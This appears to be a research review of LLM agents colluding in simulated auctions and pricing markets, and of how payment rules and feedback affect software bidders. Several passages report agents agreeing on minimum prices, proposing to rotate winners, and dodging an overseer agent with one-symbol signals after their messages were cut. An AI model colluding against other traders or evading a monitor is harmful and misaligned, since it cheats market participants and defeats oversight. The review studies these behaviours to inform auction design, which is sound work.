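In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a market in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. Five sellers had costs of $80 per lot of metal, five buyers valued a lot at $100, and each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. GPT-4.1 played all the buyers and sellers. The sellers could message each other every round in 10 sessions, but not in another 10.

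The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so some of the difference could be chance. With messages, the sellers' asking prices were also higher and grew more alike over time. Without messages, sellers asked for no more than $90 after the first 10 rounds. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, so this is evidence against lasting silent collusion in a market with five sellers and buyers who bargain back.

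Messaging did not clearly increase the sellers' total profit, which averaged $451 with messages and $613 without, again with overlapping intervals. Dividing each figure by the corresponding average margin suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers who encouraged each other to hold out for a better price apparently lost sales.

The $90 benchmark is also a weak test for collusion. Five sellers will sell at anything above $80 and five buyers will buy at anything below $100, so supply equals demand at every price in between, and Agrawal and colleagues picked the midpoint. A price of $92 is therefore not evidence of collusion, and the differences between conditions are more informative than the distance from $90.

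In a further experiment, sellers with messages faced an overseer, pressure from their own chief executive, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Neither | $90.52 |
| Overseer | $86.24 |
| Pressure | $96.26 |
| Overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

The overseer was another agent that read the messages. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences for colluding. If the overseer found a flagrant case, the software cut all later messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which could mean "lower your price". The overseer reduced prices when there was no other pressure, but otherwise made practically no difference.

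The pressure was a message that management would "decommission" agents that failed to keep healthy margins. Agrawal and colleagues found more talk of coordination in these agents' reasoning. But the message also said that management was tracking the average price of each agent's closed trades. An agent scored this way has a reason to hold out for a high price even without colluding, so not all of the jump to $96 is evidence of collusion.

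Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* used sealed bids. Three buyers and three sellers, all LLMs, traded for eight rounds and could send private messages to anyone, with no suggestion of what to say. Another model, o3, then read the logs and scored each agent from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and GPT-4o in 23%. In one game, o4-mini announced an asking price of 79, asked another seller to stay at 80 or above, and proposed swapping places in the next round.

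Messages like that are explicit collusion by any definition. The percentages are less reliable, because they depend on a single model, o3, to classify what is illegal, and o3 was also one of the 13 models in the experiment. There is no comparison of prices with and without messages. The prompts also told each agent that it was only an "execution algorithm" and that risk checks happened elsewhere, which may have made the agents less careful about the law.

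In some games, sellers could not write to each other and made arrangements with buyers instead. For example, a seller would ask 14 and have the buyer bid 50. The rules set the price at the midpoint, so they traded at 32. Their extreme offers made the auction very likely to match them. This hurts the other traders and defeats the purpose of sealed bids, but it is closer to a private sale than to a cartel.

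Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. All of them paid a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

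Anthropic counts both the agreement and the matching prices as collusion. The agreement clearly is, but prices can also match because of competition. Sellers with identical costs who undercut each other until no profit is left all end up at the same price, in this case about 10. Anthropic doesn't report the prices the silent agents reached, or how prices varied with the number of agents.

The same post suggests that prices may also match because copies of a model tend to do the same thing. When 30 agents started work on a shared game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Similar agents may therefore find it easy both to settle on a common price and to abandon it.

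### Telling tacit collusion from poor bidding

A language model may bid low because it expects retaliation, has misread the rules or is following a hint in its prompt, and the bid looks the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter can change a condition that matters for tacit collusion and check whether the bids change too.

The first check is a one-shot control, in which agents bid in the same format with the same values but have no later auctions. Suppose two agents know that an item is worth 10 to both of them. If they bid 7 in a single auction, expectations about how the other will react later can't be the reason. If they bid 9.99 in a single auction but 7 when they meet every day, repetition is probably the reason for the lower bids. LLM bidders can miss the equilibrium in one-off auctions too, so the baseline is what they actually bid in the control rather than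 the equilibrium bid.

A one-shot control for Fish and colleagues' agents would have to drop the instruction to maximise profit "in the long run", and their results show that small changes in wording can greatly affect how the agents behave. Giving each agent a new rival in every round would need less rewording. The agent could still learn from experience, but it would have no reason to expect its current rival to punish it in a later round.

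A forced undercut tests for retaliation directly. The name comes from pricing, and in a sale it means forcing one agent to outbid the other:

1. Let two agents bid until they settle, say at 5 for an item worth 10.
2. Save the state of the run and make two copies.
3. In one copy, replace one agent's next bid with 6. Change nothing in the other.
4. From then on, have a script bid 5 for that agent in both copies, and compare how its rival bids.

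A bid of 6.01 from the rival in the next round is not yet retaliation, because that is its most profitable bid if it expects the first agent to bid 6 again. A jump to 10 gives up all profit in that round and looks like punishment. Bidding high for several rounds after the first agent has gone back to 5 also looks like punishment.

A little retaliation is enough to keep bids down. The forced bid earns the agent 4 instead of the 2.5 it could have expected, a gain of 1.5, but a single round in which the rival then bids 10 costs it 2.5. If the rival doesn't retaliate, the agent could have outbid it and kept the gain, so the low bids look more like a mistake than a strategy. The agent might still hold back because it wrongly expects punishment. Implantation can detect that belief, whereas a forced bid only shows how the rival actually responds. Because LLM outputs vary by chance, the experimenter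 would need many pairs of copies, but software that can reset a run for implantation could also produce these.

Changing the number of bidders is even easier, but the results are also easier to misread. Tacit collusion should become harder as bidders join, which should improve prices for the auctioneer. But prices would also improve if the bidders were merely careless, because the best of many careless bids is usually a good one. For example, if bidders value an item at 10 and choose bids at random between 5 and 10, the winning bid averages 8.33 with two bidders, 9.17 with five and 9.55 with ten, while the average bid stays at 7.5. The experimenter should therefore look at the individual bids as well as the price. With private values, the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction also rises with the number of bidders, so each group size needs its own benchmark.

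| Experiment | Models | Comparisons that bear on tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, auctions | GPT-4 | Two reminders in the prompt |
| Fish and colleagues, pricing | GPT-4, later GPT-5.2 | Implanted plans; responses to the rival's past prices |
| Tolety | Several | Different numbers of bidders |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With and without messages |
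| Mazur | 13 models | No messages between sellers in some games |
| Anthropic | Not stated | With and without a private channel |

Fish and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues, Mazur, and Anthropic don't report a one-shot control or a forced undercut. Fish and colleagues' auctions and pricing games also always had two players. Turning off messages between the agents shows how much they gain from talking, but any bid suppression that remains could be tacit collusion or error. Tolety's result is the only one here that changes with the number of bidders, and it fits tacit collusion better than it fits a simple hint in the prompt.

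### Whether LLM traders reach the competitive price at all

Calling a high price collusive assumes that agents who weren't colluding would have reached the competitive one. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested this by repeating a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith had people trade with each other. There were 11 buyers and 11 sellers, who each knew only their own limit. Supply met demand at a price of $2.00 and six trades. The agents traded for five rounds and could see everyone's offers but not send messages. Each model had 10 runs, and these are the averages for the last round:

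| Traders | Trades | Price | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

None of the models fully reached the competitive outcome, and the smallest came closest. Two ended above $2.00, which in another study might have been mistaken for collusion between sellers. GPT-5.4 ended below $2.00, which is worse for sellers.

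The offers show how this happened. Agents mostly improved on the best offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed, and many rounds ended before they traded. Later offers also moved towards the first one. When one side had opened, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side nearly always began at their own limit, where they would make no profit if somebody accepted. Agents can trade this badly without any understanding between sellers.

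Struski and colleagues say their results call into question the double-auction study by Agrawal and colleagues, who had suggested that sellers who cut their prices by a cent at a time might be signalling a wish to cooperate. These small cuts now look more like a habit of LLM traders.

The objection is strong against any study that only compares prices with a theoretical benchmark. It does not weaken the evidence from a message proposing a minimum price, and it barely weakens the evidence from implantation, which compares the same agent in the same market with and without a particular plan. It applies with moderate strength to Fish and colleagues' auctions. GPT-4 was able to reach the competitive outcome there, since the second group bid close to full value, but only that group, which had the helpful reminder, did so.

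Struski and colleagues' market is also an imperfect baseline. The same traders met in all five rounds, so they could have reacted to each other, though silent collusion among 11 sellers would be surprising. Each round ended after 300 turns, and the slower models might have traded more if they had had more time.

### Whether newer models do the same

Fish and colleagues got their auction result from a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt, in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Average profit was 27.19, a little over 40% of the way from the competitive level of 22.29 to the monopoly level of 33.75. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it gained less from doing so than GPT-4,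 which had come close to monopoly profit with the same prompt. They also report that their follow-up study found high pricing, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

They report no new auctions with GPT-5.2. All the models that Agrawal and colleagues and Mazur named now have successors, as does GPT-5.2. In Anthropic's more recent pricing game, agents still readily fixed prices when they could talk. The GPT-4 runs remain the main evidence on first-price auctions in which bidders can't communicate. Repeating all 24 runs on a current model would take 14,400 bids, and a one-shot control would add few more.

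## Choose the payment rule and the bidding format

In theory, first-price auctions resist collusion better than second-price auctions. In a second-price auction, a member of a bidding ring who outbids the designated winner has to pay that winner's high bid, so cheating gains them nothing. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz had Q-learning programs bid against each other in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, second-price auctions stayed competitive and first-price auctions earned only about a quarter as much. Among simulations with other bidding software, some favor first-price auctions and others favor second-price.

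None of those bidders was a language model. LLM bidders also make mistakes that depend on the format, so an auctioneer has to consider how easily they can bid correctly in each format as well as how easily they can collude.

### Why first-price bids fell in the simulation

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated first-price and second-price auctions with two bidders who each valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After each auction, a bidder learned only whether it had won. They ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In a single auction, both bidders would bid 0.95 in equilibrium under either format. The second-price bidders ended up bidding 0.95, so average revenue was 0.95. The first-price bidders ended up bidding much less, by amounts that varied a lot between runs, and average revenue was 0.24.

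The theory of repeated auctions does not predict this gap. For patient bidders, keeping both bids low is about equally hard in the two formats, and taking turns winning is much easier in a second-price auction. The programs also were not punishing each other, since they kept no record of their rival's actions.

The important factor is how the programs behave after one of them tries a new bid. Suppose Ada and Ben use such programs in a first-price auction, and both programs have settled on a bid of 0.30.

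1. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average.
2. Ada's program experiments with 0.35. It wins every time and earns 0.65, so it moves to 0.35.
3. Ben's program now earns nothing at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid sinks, and it tries others.
4. If Ben's program tries 0.60, it wins, but it soon finds that 0.40 wins just as often and costs less. So it comes down to one step above Ada's bid.
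5. When the two programs happen to bid the same again, say 0.35, each earns only 0.325. Ada's table still has a higher figure for 0.30, so her program tries going back. Sooner or later both settle on a low bid, and the cycle starts again.

A second-price rule removes the winner's incentive to lower its bid. If Ben's program bids 0.60 against Ada's 0.35, it pays 0.35, and it would pay the same if it bid 0.40. Ada's program therefore has to bid above 0.60 to win anything, and the bids climb to 0.95.

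Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested three other explanations by changing the simulation:

- The algorithm might simply be good at finding dominant strategies. They tried rules under which the winner pays a mixture of the two bids, which have no dominant strategy. Bidders still competed when the mixture was close to the second-price rule, and did so less and less often as it moved towards the first-price rule.
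- Profitable experiments might be rarer in first-price auctions. If both bid 0.35, any higher bid pays off at once under second-price rules, but only bids up to 0.65 do under first-price rules. Allowing experiments only with neighbouring bids removed this difference and left the results much the same.
- Second-price bidders might never come across low bids. When both started at 0.40, the second-price bidders climbed back to the competitive level and the first-price bidders stayed low.

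Adding an artificial pull towards lower bids pushed bids below the equilibrium in both formats, which supports the explanation in the numbered steps. *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, a short survey by Banchio and Skrzypacz from December 2022, adds that the programs rarely settle on the very lowest bids, because they keep learning that a slightly higher bid wins.

The finding is narrow because it comes from specific implementations of identical Q-learning bidders, as *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out. In the original simulations, telling first-price bidders the lowest bid that would have won was enough to make them competitive. Adding a third bidder raised revenue, but not to the competitive level.

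Second-price auctions don't always prevent Q-learning bidders from colluding. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, analysed a game in which two owners first choose how much their programs experiment. In every equilibrium of this game, both owners earn more than they would in the equilibrium of a single auction. This holds for both first-price and second-price auctions. It's unclear how many real bidders this describes, since a survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), found little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely for pricing.

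### Other bidding software can reverse the result

Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, compared first-price and second-price auctions in simulations where the bidders used Q-learning, pacing or contextual bandits, with hundreds of runs of up to 100,000 auctions each. Contextual bandits estimate what each bid would earn given what they can observe, such as their own value, and ignore how the current bid might affect later auctions. One such algorithm, LinUCB, favours bids it has little data on. Another, Thompson sampling, chooses each bid with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

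| Software | Effect of more bidders, as a share of average revenue | Format that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 11% | No clear difference |
| Q-learning, varying values | 12% | Second-price, by a little |
| LinUCB | 29% | Second-price |
| Thompson sampling | Smaller than for LinUCB | Second-price |
| Pacing with a running price on budget money | 27% | First-price |
| Pacing that corrects for over- or underspending | 18% | First-price |

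The number of bidders mattered more than the format or any algorithm setting for the Q-learning programs and the bandits, which had no budgets. For the pacing programs, the tightness of the budget mattered most.

The first row seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, probably because Rawat changed many settings at once and measured the average effect of each. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two bidders who learned very little after each auction. Some of Rawat's programs updated their estimates for every possible bid at once, which is what made first-price bidders competitive in the earlier simulations. A large gap in some runs could therefore almost disappear in the average.

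Rawat treats each simulation as a black box and doesn't explain why pacing reverses the result, but the payment rule may be the reason. Say a click is worth $10 to an advertiser with plenty of budget left, and the next-highest bid is $8. A simple pacing program lowers its bids only to make the budget last, so it bids the full $10. It pays $10 under first-price rules and $8 under second-price rules.

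An auctioneer who mistook low bids from pacing programs for collusion, and knew only the Q-learning result, might switch to second-price rules. In Rawat's simulations, that switch would have reduced revenue further.

An LLM bidder doesn't belong to any of these classes, and its built-in assumptions about auctions may be wrong for the one it is in.

### How well LLM bidders play each format

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024; current version September 2026) tested five models in seven settings. In each auction, three copies of one model bid with instructions to maximise expected profit. They received new values each time and no feedback from earlier auctions. The table shows the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically correct one, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The figures for people are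 reconstructions from published experiments, and a dash means fewer than ten usable bids.

| Setting | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
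| Clock showing exits, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Clock hiding exits, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |

(Related values are still private, but they share a random component, so they tend to be high or low together.)

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, and did best in clock auctions. Llama 3 8B, a small model, bid far from the correct amount in every format. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the correct amount in the sealed-bid auctions with private values.

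A seller cares about the direction of these errors as well as their size. In first-price auctions with independent values, between 86% and 98% of the three middling models' clear errors were bids above the equilibrium, which is good for the seller. In second-price auctions, 81% of GPT-4o's clear errors and all of Gemini's were bids below value. Claude's errors were more often bids above value, as people's are, except when values were related.

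So the first-price auction can earn more, even though it is harder to bid in. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes ran auctions with three bidders whose values were between 0 and 49. GPT-4o bid on average 82% of its value in first-price auctions, where the correct share is 67%, and 88% in second-price auctions, where it is 100%. If every bid were exactly the average share, a first-price auction would raise about 30.1 (0.82 times the expected highest value, 36.75) and a second-price auction about 21.6 (0.88 times the expected second-highest value, 24.5). With correct bidding, both would raise 24.5. This applies only to one-off sales, since GPT-4 sometimes bid well below its value in the repeated first-price auctions run by Fish and colleagues.

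GPT-4o bid such similar shares because it used the same reasoning for both rules. In sealed second-price auctions, the models' most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o said it would bid below value in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans. When the winner paid the third-highest bid, which calls for bidding above value, it still planned to bid below value 60% of the time.

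The average error in second-price bids was −0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, −1.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, −3.3 for GPT-4o and −5.3 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude's average understates its errors because its high and low bids partly cancel out. These were single auctions, so the models could not have bid low to gain in a future auction. An auctioneer who treated every second-price bid below value as a sign of collusion would therefore accuse many bidders that were not colluding.

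Experience may not fix this. When Shah and colleagues repeated the sealed auctions and showed bidders the earlier results, they found no meaningful learning.

### Stronger models and misleading descriptions

Stronger models need almost no correction in second-price auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* also covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids in the standard auction were off by 0.03 on average. Many of their plans contained a formal argument for bidding the true value.

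Some models bid less accurately when the rules were described differently. The experimenters reworded the second-price rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. The rule didn't change, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of 8.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 0.12 to 2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 5 had often correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead, and bid two-thirds of its value.

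If all three bidders did that, the seller's average revenue would fall from 24.5 to 16.3, as if they had agreed on a discount. Human bidders are unlikely to all misread a rule in exactly the same way at once, but copies of one model might. An auctioneer that changes its rulebook should therefore test the new wording on the models its bidders use.

Good wording can also help weaker models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma together, the typical distance between bid and value was 3.20. It fell to 1.95 when the prompt added that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", and to 1.29 when the prompt described what happens after winning and after losing. Both improvements become less certain after a correction for the 20 prompts the experimenters tried.

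Asking models to think harder did not reliably help. Prompting the models to predict what other bidders would do raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it to 4.71. An auctioneer can explain its rules well, but it can't stop a bidder's owner from adding instructions like these.

### Several items, common values and who wins

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items by charging each winner the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. With one item, that is the second-highest bid. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a VCG auction with one item and three bidders, which is in effect a second-price auction. All 30 of Llama 4 Scout's winning bids equaled its value of 90. Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value once in 30, with bids between 75 and 100.

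The right bidder won every time with both models, but the test isn't demanding, since the other two values are 65 and 40 in the example Albayaydh and Zhao give. They also report truthfulness only for the winner's bid, while the seller's revenue depends on the runner-up's bid. The test doesn't cover valuing and bidding on combinations of items, which is what makes VCG difficult in practice.

Common values are harder for all the models. Even GPT-5 mini was 30.2% off in first-price auctions and 14.8% off in second-price ones. All five models did worse under first-price rules, where a winner that has been too optimistic pays its whole bid instead of the runner-up's. (Most of the common-value results rest on about 30 bids per model.)

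*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found the same weakness in ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents, which shaded their bids too little when the item looked valuable and so suffered from the winner's curse. In this study, feedback on past results did help. The study also found that equilibrium bids may not be the best reply to such opponents. Overbidding raises the seller's revenue at first, but a winner that loses money may default or stay away next time.

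The bidder who values the item most can still win when bids are low. If Ada and Ben both shade by a third, Ada still outbids Ben by 6.67 to 5.33. If only Ada shades, Ben wins with 8 although he values the painting less. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) argues that in markets where AI models compete to answer queries, shading wastes value only when bidders shade by different amounts. A first-price auction may therefore pick the right winner when every bidder uses the same model, but may pick the wrong winner when a careful model bids against a crude one.

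Auction format made only a small difference to efficiency in *BLAST* (2026), a simulation of LLM agents trading radio spectrum. In one scenario with different kinds of agents, the LLM agents achieved 75% efficiency in first-price auctions and 71% in second-price auctions. A simple formula achieved 75% in both.

### Why a clock is easier

A sealed second-price auction and an ascending clock auction reward the same strategy, but the strategy is easier to see in the clock auction. The economist Shengwu Li made this difference precise in 2017. He called a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder could first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A format is obviously strategy-proof if it offers every bidder such a strategy.

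Ada's value is 10, and the clock has reached 6. If she leaves now, she gains zero. If she stays and plans to leave at 10, the worst she can do is also zero, so staying is obviously right. Once the price reaches 10, the most she can gain by staying is zero, so leaving is obviously right. She can make both decisions without thinking about Ben and Cleo.

In the sealed auction, the worst result of bidding 10 is again a gain of zero, but the best result of bidding 9 is a large gain, if the others bid 1. To see that 10 is still the better bid, Ada has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. LLM bidders seem to skip this comparison.

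In *Engineering Simplicity*, the clock auction reduced average errors to −0.1 for Claude, −1.2 for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-4o and −0.3 for Gemma. Nearly all the worst mistakes from the sealed auction, some of them $10 to $20, disappeared. Claude dropped out close to its value whether or not it had written down the rule of staying in while the price is below its value. The format seems to help even when the model can't explain why its choice is right.

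Describing a sealed auction as a clock auction is an easier option, but its results are less reliable. Shah and colleagues told bidders to treat their sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

A real clock also requires many more decisions. With 50-cent steps, a bidder that values the item at $40 has to answer about 80 times. GPT-5 mini never completed the procedure in Shah and colleagues' tests. It stated the correct strategy instead of going through the steps, so the experimenters got no usable bids from it. An auctioneer that runs a clock for software bidders should probably let each bidder submit its exit price once and have the auction system withdraw the bidder at that price.

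### What a clock lets rivals see

The drawback of an open clock is that bidders can see what their rivals do. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo bid against each other every week, and Ben usually drops out at a price of 5 when it is Ada's turn to win. If he stays in past 5 one week, Ada sees it immediately and can retaliate when it is his turn. In a sealed auction with secret results, she couldn't tell whether Ben or Cleo had bid higher than usual.

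The clock experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues were single auctions, so they can't show whether LLM bidders would use this view to collude. There is some reason to expect that they would. Small groups of LLM bidders coordinated silently in Tolety's simulated Dutch auctions, which also run on a clock, and Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices by watching a public list.

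A clock auction that hides bidders' exits until it ends is a reasonable compromise. Zhu, Shah and Parkes used this design, so the improvements they measured didn't depend on seeing rivals drop out. For GPT-4o, the only model with enough bids in both versions, Shah and colleagues measured an error of 0.5% with exits hidden and 0.8% with exits shown, but people seem to do a little better when they can see exits.

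Hiding exits has three limits:

- With two bidders it hides nothing from the winner. The clock stops when one of them leaves, so the winner learns exactly when its rival gave up. Two bidders are also the case in which tacit collusion is easiest.
- It doesn't break up a ring that has already agreed on a winner, because cheating pays no better than before.
- When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, hiding the exits gives up part of the English auction's revenue advantage.

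Online marketplaces face a similar choice about how an auction closes. In an imitation of eBay run by Shah and colleagues, GPT-4o agents set a maximum bid and could raise it until the end. With a fixed closing time, the winner made its last increase in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, that happened in 2 of 30. An extension gives honest rivals time to respond to a late bid, but it also gives colluding bidders time to respond when one of them breaks their agreement.

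### Do LLM bidders take turns?

Bidders taking turns winning is the form of collusion that should worry a second-price auctioneer most, and nobody seems to have published a test of it with LLM bidders. Fish and colleagues tested only first-price auctions. Shah and colleagues ran repeated sealed auctions but looked for learning, not for patterns in who won.

The competitive second-price result from Q-learning is little evidence about this risk, because the programs couldn't take turns winning. Banchio and Skrzypacz deliberately used programs with no record of past auctions, since programs with one are by design more likely to collude. Taking turns requires only that bidders know who won, and an LLM bidder with the last 100 results in its prompt has that information. Banchio and Skrzypacz note that taking turns also tends to be more profitable than keeping everyone's bids equally low, particularly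 in second-price auctions.

For example, if Ada and Ben both value an item at 10, Ada could bid 10 and Ben 0 in odd rounds, and they could swap bids in even rounds. The seller would get nothing, and each bidder would earn 5 per round on average. As in a ring, neither bidder gains by cheating. Starting the rotation is difficult because the bidders have to guess whose turn it is without communicating, and a bidder that follows the one-shot advice to always bid its value will never give the other a turn.

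LLM agents do come up with the idea of taking turns when they can talk to each other. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, an account of Mazur's experiment, quotes Grok 4 telling other sellers, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". Grok 4 also told one seller to sit out when a trade would be unprofitable. This doesn't show that agents would find the same arrangement without communicating.

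A direct test for turn-taking would need only a few hundred second-price auctions per pair of agents. The agents would have equal values and learn only who won and at what price. If they competed, they would win in random order at a price near their shared value of 10. If they took turns, the winners would alternate, with a high winning bid and a low price. The experimenter would need to see both alternating winners and low prices, because winners can alternate by chance for a few rounds and plain underbidding can also produce a low price.

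### Which format to choose

The case for each format depends on who is bidding and how often. For a one-off sale of an item with a private value, a sealed first-price auction looks best if the seller fears that bidders will collude, and errors by mid-capability models would tend to raise its revenue. If the priority is to find the bidder who values the item most, and the models are weak or varied, a clock auction that hides when bidders drop out is easier to bid well in.

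The payment rule is hardest to choose for a repeated auction with two or three LLM bidders. There is evidence that LLM bidders suppress their bids under first-price rules, but almost no evidence about how they behave under second-price rules. Switching to second-price rules because Q-learning bidders behaved well under them would be a guess. Attracting another serious bidder would probably help more than choosing either rule.

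| Bidders | First-price | Sealed second-price | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of people or firms, one sale | Cheating pays, so the ring tends to break up | Ring can hold together | Ring can hold together |
| Q-learning | Revenue of 0.24 for Banchio and Skrzypacz; no clear format gap for Rawat with constant values | Revenue of 0.95 for Banchio and Skrzypacz | Not simulated |
| Contextual bandits | Lower revenue | Higher revenue | Not simulated |
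| Pacing algorithms | Higher revenue | Lower revenue | Not simulated |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, single auction | Mostly above the equilibrium bid | Mostly below value, though Claude often bids above it | Close to value |
| Stronger models, single auction | GPT-5 mini almost exactly right | Almost exactly right, unless the wording misleads them | Some stay close to value; GPT-5 mini gave no usable bids |
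| LLM bidders, repeated auctions | Low bids from GPT-4 with one of two prompts | Turn-taking untested | Untested, but low competition in small Dutch auctions |

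## Choose the reserve price, the lots and what bidders see

Under any payment rule, an auctioneer also decides the lowest price it will accept, how to divide what it is selling into lots, and what to tell bidders after each auction. The best-known proposal for software bidders is to tell each one the minimum bid to win, meaning the lowest bid that would have won the auction just finished, as Google does in display advertising. This made Q-learning bidders competitive in simulations, but GPT-4 bidders with the same information still bid low under one prompt.

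### Why the minimum bid to win helps Q-learners

The first-price bidders in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* kept returning to low bids because each program updated only its estimate for the bid it had just made. When Ada's and Ben's programs moved up from 0.30 to 0.35, their old estimates for 0.30 were still higher than their estimates for 0.35.

If the auctioneer reveals that 0.35 was the bid to beat, Ada's program can work out what every possible bid would have earned:

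| Ada's bid | Profit when Ben bids 0.35 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 on average, because of the tie |
| 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

It then corrects the whole table at once, so the estimate for 0.30 drops and 0.40 becomes the best bid. Ben's program does the same, and they outbid each other step by step. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids ended close to the competitive level. They tended to stop at 0.90, where each program earns 0.05 on average and would earn the same by raising its own bid to 0.95.

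*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), by Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza, generalises the idea. After the auction, the designer sends each bidder a menu of the outcomes it could have had with other bids. For a single item, the menu only has to state the minimum bid to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz report in their survey that a menu is the least information that guarantees competition from a class of learning algorithms, so an auctioneer facing such bidders need not publish more.

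Other simulations are less encouraging. Half of Rawat's Q-learning programs with constant values updated every entry at once. Sellers earned about 9% less from them than from programs that updated one entry at a time, and about 4% less in first-price auctions alone. Rawat doesn't explain this. Many of the programs had features that the earlier ones lacked, such as a memory of the last winning bid, so the remedy may depend on software details that an auctioneer can't see.

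### What LLM bidders made of it

Fish and colleagues told both groups of GPT-4 agents in their auctions the minimum bid needed to win. The group that was also reminded about lower payments still bid low, so this feedback isn't always enough to prevent low bids. Because every agent got the feedback, the experiment can't show whether bids would have been even lower without it.

One agent's records suggest a reason. It valued the item at 1, bid 0.90 in the first round and won, then learned that 0.30 would have been enough. It wrote in its notes that competition was low, bid 0.40 in the second round and lost to a bid of 0.50. A Q-learning program would also have lowered its estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.90, but by a fixed formula, whereas the LLM treated one result as evidence about its rival and used it to plan its next bid.

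Feedback can raise bids by showing losers that they should have bid more, or lower them by showing winners that they could have bid less. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites experiments in which feedback significantly affected people's first-price bids, especially when it showed them what they had missed. In 2008, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok predicted that people would bid less on average if winners also learned how much they had overpaid than if only losers learned what they had missed. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats their experiment with LLM buyers.

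An auctioneer could therefore tell losers the winning bid and tell winners nothing. This idea is worth testing in auctions where LLM agents bid against each other. In the repeated experiment, the buyers face two computerised rivals that always bid two-thirds of their values, so they cannot collude.

### The same information helps bidders punish

Bidders who collude by keeping everyone's bids equally low have to notice when somebody bids more, whereas those who take turns winning only have to know who won.

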